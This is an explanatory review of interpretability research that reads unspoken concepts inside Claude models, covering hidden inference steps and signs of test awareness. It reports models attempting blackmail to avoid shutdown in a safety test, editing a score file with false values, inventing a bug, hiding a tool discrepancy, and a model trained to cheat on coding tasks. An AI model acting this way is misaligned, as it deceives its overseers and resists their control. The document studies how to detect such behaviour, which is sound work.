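| Name an author who wrote in it | Yes | Yes |
| Continue the passage | Yes | No |
| Notice a sentence in another language | Yes | No |
| Break lines at the right width | No | No |
| Give the number of characters | Yes | Yes |
| Give the first letter of that number | Yes | Yes |

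The line-breaking task produces a false negative in the lens, because information about the width affects the text without appearing as a word. The failed swap adds little evidence, since there were no visible numbers to swap. The model probably stores the width in another form and converts it to a number only when a question requires one.

Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a model can generally use well-practised skills without readable words, and that it might also carry out a harmful behaviour this way if training had reinforced the behaviour enough. A readout without words such as "deceive" is therefore weak evidence that a model is being honest.

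### Steps in an inference

Unspoken words can also affect a model's answer without being words it plans to write. When asked how many legs a web-spinning animal has, the model uses "spider" to work out the next token, and it doesn't need to choose words that lead up to "spider". Swapping "spider" for "ant" makes the model write "6". If "spider" were a planned word, the swap should make it write "ant" instead.

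Gurnee and colleagues found that, on the full set of two-step questions, such swaps worked in 70% of trials on both Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, and in 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5.

If these swaps worked only because the direction for "spider" contained some of the direction for "8", they should take effect at the same depth as swaps of the answer itself. In Sonnet 4.5, they took effect about 17% earlier in the layers, which suggests that the model used the animal before computing the answer.

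The researchers also derived directions for the intermediate concepts without the lens, by averaging activations from prompts that implied the same concept in different ways. They split each direction into a part that the lens could read and a remainder. The readable part usually made up only 10% to 15% of the direction's variance, but swapping it changed the answer to match the new concept in 61% of 90 questions. Swapping the remainder did so in 28%, which fell to 6% when the researchers stopped the remainder from affecting the readable part.

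This is strong evidence of hidden reasoning, at least in the sense of unspoken steps towards an answer. But the model can take these steps without any aim beyond completing the sentence.

### Signs that a model suspects a test

One of Anthropic's safety tests checks whether a model will resort to blackmail. The model works as an email assistant and learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the model down. Before Sonnet 4.5 wrote anything, the lens showed "leverage" at the emails about the affair and "threat" and "survival" at the shutdown notice. It also showed "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt.

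To find out whether these last words mattered, Gurnee and colleagues removed the directions for 28 such words and word fragments, including "scenario" and "simulation". They ran six versions of the test 30 times each. The model wrote that it was in a test in 3% of runs, down from 71%, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs (7%), up from none. In most runs it still refused, often arguing that blackmail was wrong whatever the situation.

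Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, concludes that the model's good behaviour may have depended partly on detecting that it was in a test. In the commentaries by Dehaene and colleagues, Neel Nanda suggests that removing these directions may instead have made the model less likely to write words such as "test" in its reasoning, which may then have changed its decision. Nanda still expects a real effect, because the unaltered model never attempted blackmail, even in the runs where it didn't mention a test (about 50 of the 180). Removing 28 unrelated directions would help to show how much of the change came from disturbing the model in general.

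The natural language autoencoder, which describes activations in sentences, gave similar signs in Claude Opus 4.6. In one run of the blackmail test, the model refused without mentioning a test, but the autoencoder's description included "a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can observe the model's true belief. They therefore checked whether their measure changed when the belief should change:

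- **Tests and real use.** They sampled 50 tokens from each response and flagged it if the description of any of them suggested awareness of a test. This happened in more than 5% of responses in 10 of 16 test suites. In seven of those ten, the model never mentioned a test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives figures of 26% for SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and less than 1% for ordinary conversations with Claude.
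- **Steering.** Adding a direction for "this is a test" raised the measure in all six suites they tried, and subtracting it lowered the measure.
- **More realistic prompts.** When they rewrote test questions to look like ordinary requests, the measure fell or stayed the same in all eleven suites, although some of the differences were within the range of chance.

The steering result is the least informative, because adding a direction for "test" should make words about tests appear in almost any readout. The other two results are better evidence because they involve no change to the activations. But a model might recognise the style of a benchmark question without drawing any conclusion about its own situation.

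The Jacobian lens's results partly match the autoencoder's. Gurnee and colleagues scored activations by how strongly the lens showed "fictional" and "simulation" compared with unrelated words. A position that the autoencoder had flagged scored higher than one it hadn't about 85% of the time. However, six of the 16 test suites scored no higher on average than ordinary conversations.

None of these figures measures how strongly a model believes it is being tested. The autoencoder's rate depends on how many tokens the researchers sample. In the blackmail test, that rate was lower than the rate at which the model openly mentioned a test.

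### From an active concept to a belief

A concept can be active because the text is about it. The autoencoder flagged two of 50 real coding sessions as showing that the model was aware of being tested, but both were conversations about designing tests. The readout had picked up the subject of the conversations, which is not evidence that the model believed it was being tested.

To believe that an email is fake, a model has to apply "fake" to that email and treat the claim as true. A list of words doesn't show what each word applies to, as Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge. Their own examples contain several uses of "fake":

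- In the blackmail test, it seems to refer to the whole scenario.
- When Claude Opus 4.5 received invented search results, it appeared next to "injection", probably because the model took the results for an attempt to manipulate it.
- When Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug in some code and decided to invent one, it seems to refer to the model's own invention.

"Fictional" is just as ambiguous, because it also appeared when Sonnet 4.5 was playing a character. A monitor that counted such words as signs of suspicion would not distinguish between these cases.

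The list also doesn't show whether the model accepts or rejects an idea. When researchers told models to ignore a concept, the concept appeared in the lens less often than when they told the models to think about it, but more often than when they didn't mention it. The word "fake" in the list could therefore be part of "this is fake", "this might be fake" or "this is not fake".

Researchers can get better evidence of a model's intentions by changing what it seems to believe and checking whether it acts accordingly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 a system prompt with a formula that rewarded even numbers, then asked it for a random odd number. It usually gave an even number, such as 42, without mentioning the reward. They took the autoencoder's description of the activation at the end of the formula, changed "reward" to "penalty", and steered the model with the difference. The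 model then gave odd numbers much more often, while steering in a random direction had less effect.

The edit didn't add the word "odd", so it can't have worked just by promoting the answer, which makes it stronger evidence of a belief than a swap that produces the inserted word. But Opus 4.6 always gave an odd number when there was no formula, so the edit may have erased the reward without creating a belief in a penalty. Asking for any number would help to distinguish these explanations, because a model that believed in a penalty should avoid even numbers more than it does without a formula. The original behaviour was also fragile, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

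### From a belief to an intention

A model that believes it is in a test may still act as it would otherwise. An intention, however, concerns what the model is going to do. It should be present before the action and help cause it. If one way of reaching the goal is blocked, a model with a stable intention should also tend to look for another.

The timing of a readout can by itself be evidence against an intention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Opus 4.6 use a calculation tool rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The autoencoder's descriptions referred to deception at the token where the model gave its answer, but not before. The researchers therefore concluded that the model was registering the discrepancy and had not planned to deceive the user. An attribution graph showed that the model had already worked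 out 491 and relied on that more than on the tool's result, which supported the conclusion that it was registering the discrepancy.

Gurnee and colleagues describe what appears to be the same kind of case, which they use as an example of words related to deceptive or rule-breaking intent. Their lens showed "hiding" before the tool returned its wrong answer and "secret" just afterwards. "Hiding" appeared early enough to be part of a plan, but they attribute it, probably correctly, to the system prompt, which presented tool calls as private.

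In another case, Opus 4.6 had to improve a system's performance score and edited the score file instead. The lens showed "realistic" in the sentence where the model decided to make the edit, and "manipulation" while it typed the false values. Anthropic describes the readout as revealing the model's intentions. "Manipulation" is weak evidence for this because it also describes what the model was visibly doing. "Realistic" is stronger evidence because it suggests a purpose, to make the false data look plausible. If the model had this purpose, suppressing "realistic" should make the invented values less plausible.

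Deception-related words can appear before a model has learned the behaviour they seem to indicate. Gurnee and colleagues examined a model at several stages of training, after other researchers had deliberately trained it to cheat on coding tasks. On ordinary coding requests, words such as "fake" and "secretly" were already common once the model had trained on documents describing ways to cheat, before reinforcement learning taught it to do so. The words became more common after reinforcement learning and less common after safety training, so they seem to follow the model's behaviour to some extent. But before reinforcement learning, they may reflect the documents the model had trained on more than any tendency to cheat.

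An apparent attitude may also have no visible effect on what a model does. The same researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between options such as better animal welfare and cheaper food, then began its answer with the option it had rejected. The lens showed "BUT", which looks like an objection, yet the model still argued for the imposed option in 88% of cases.

### Evidence of hidden reasoning, or hypotheses to test?

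In their commentary, Dehaene and Naccache see such readouts as clear signs that the model has access to a space for covert deliberation. The best support for this view is from experiments in which unspoken words change a conclusion or a decision, as in the two-step questions.

In one of these experiments, on honesty, Gurnee and colleagues trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write ethical reflections when someone interrupted a task and asked for them. They then had it report on work in which an agent had invented a software bug, without asking for any reflection. Training lowered its average score from 0.25 to 0.07, on a scale where 1 means presenting the invented bug as real. Removing the directions for words related to ethics and reflection raised the trained model's score to 0.22 but left the original model's score unchanged. So the unspoken words helped to make the trained model more honest. The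 experiment doesn't show that the model weighed honesty against other options, which "deliberation" would normally imply.

Nanda, who recommends the lens mainly for generating hypotheses, would treat unspoken signs of test awareness as moderate evidence. This is largely compatible with the position of Gurnee and colleagues, who also don't claim that reading these words is enough to monitor a model. A false positive does little harm if an auditor only uses a readout to select transcripts for closer inspection, but the auditor needs separate evidence to conclude that a model meant to deceive someone.

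In one case, Opus 4.6 replied in Russian to an English message about vodka. The autoencoder's output suggested that the model had taken the user for a Russian speaker before it reached the word "vodka". To check this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced "vodka" with "champagne", and the model still replied in Russian. They then suspected faulty training data and found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language.
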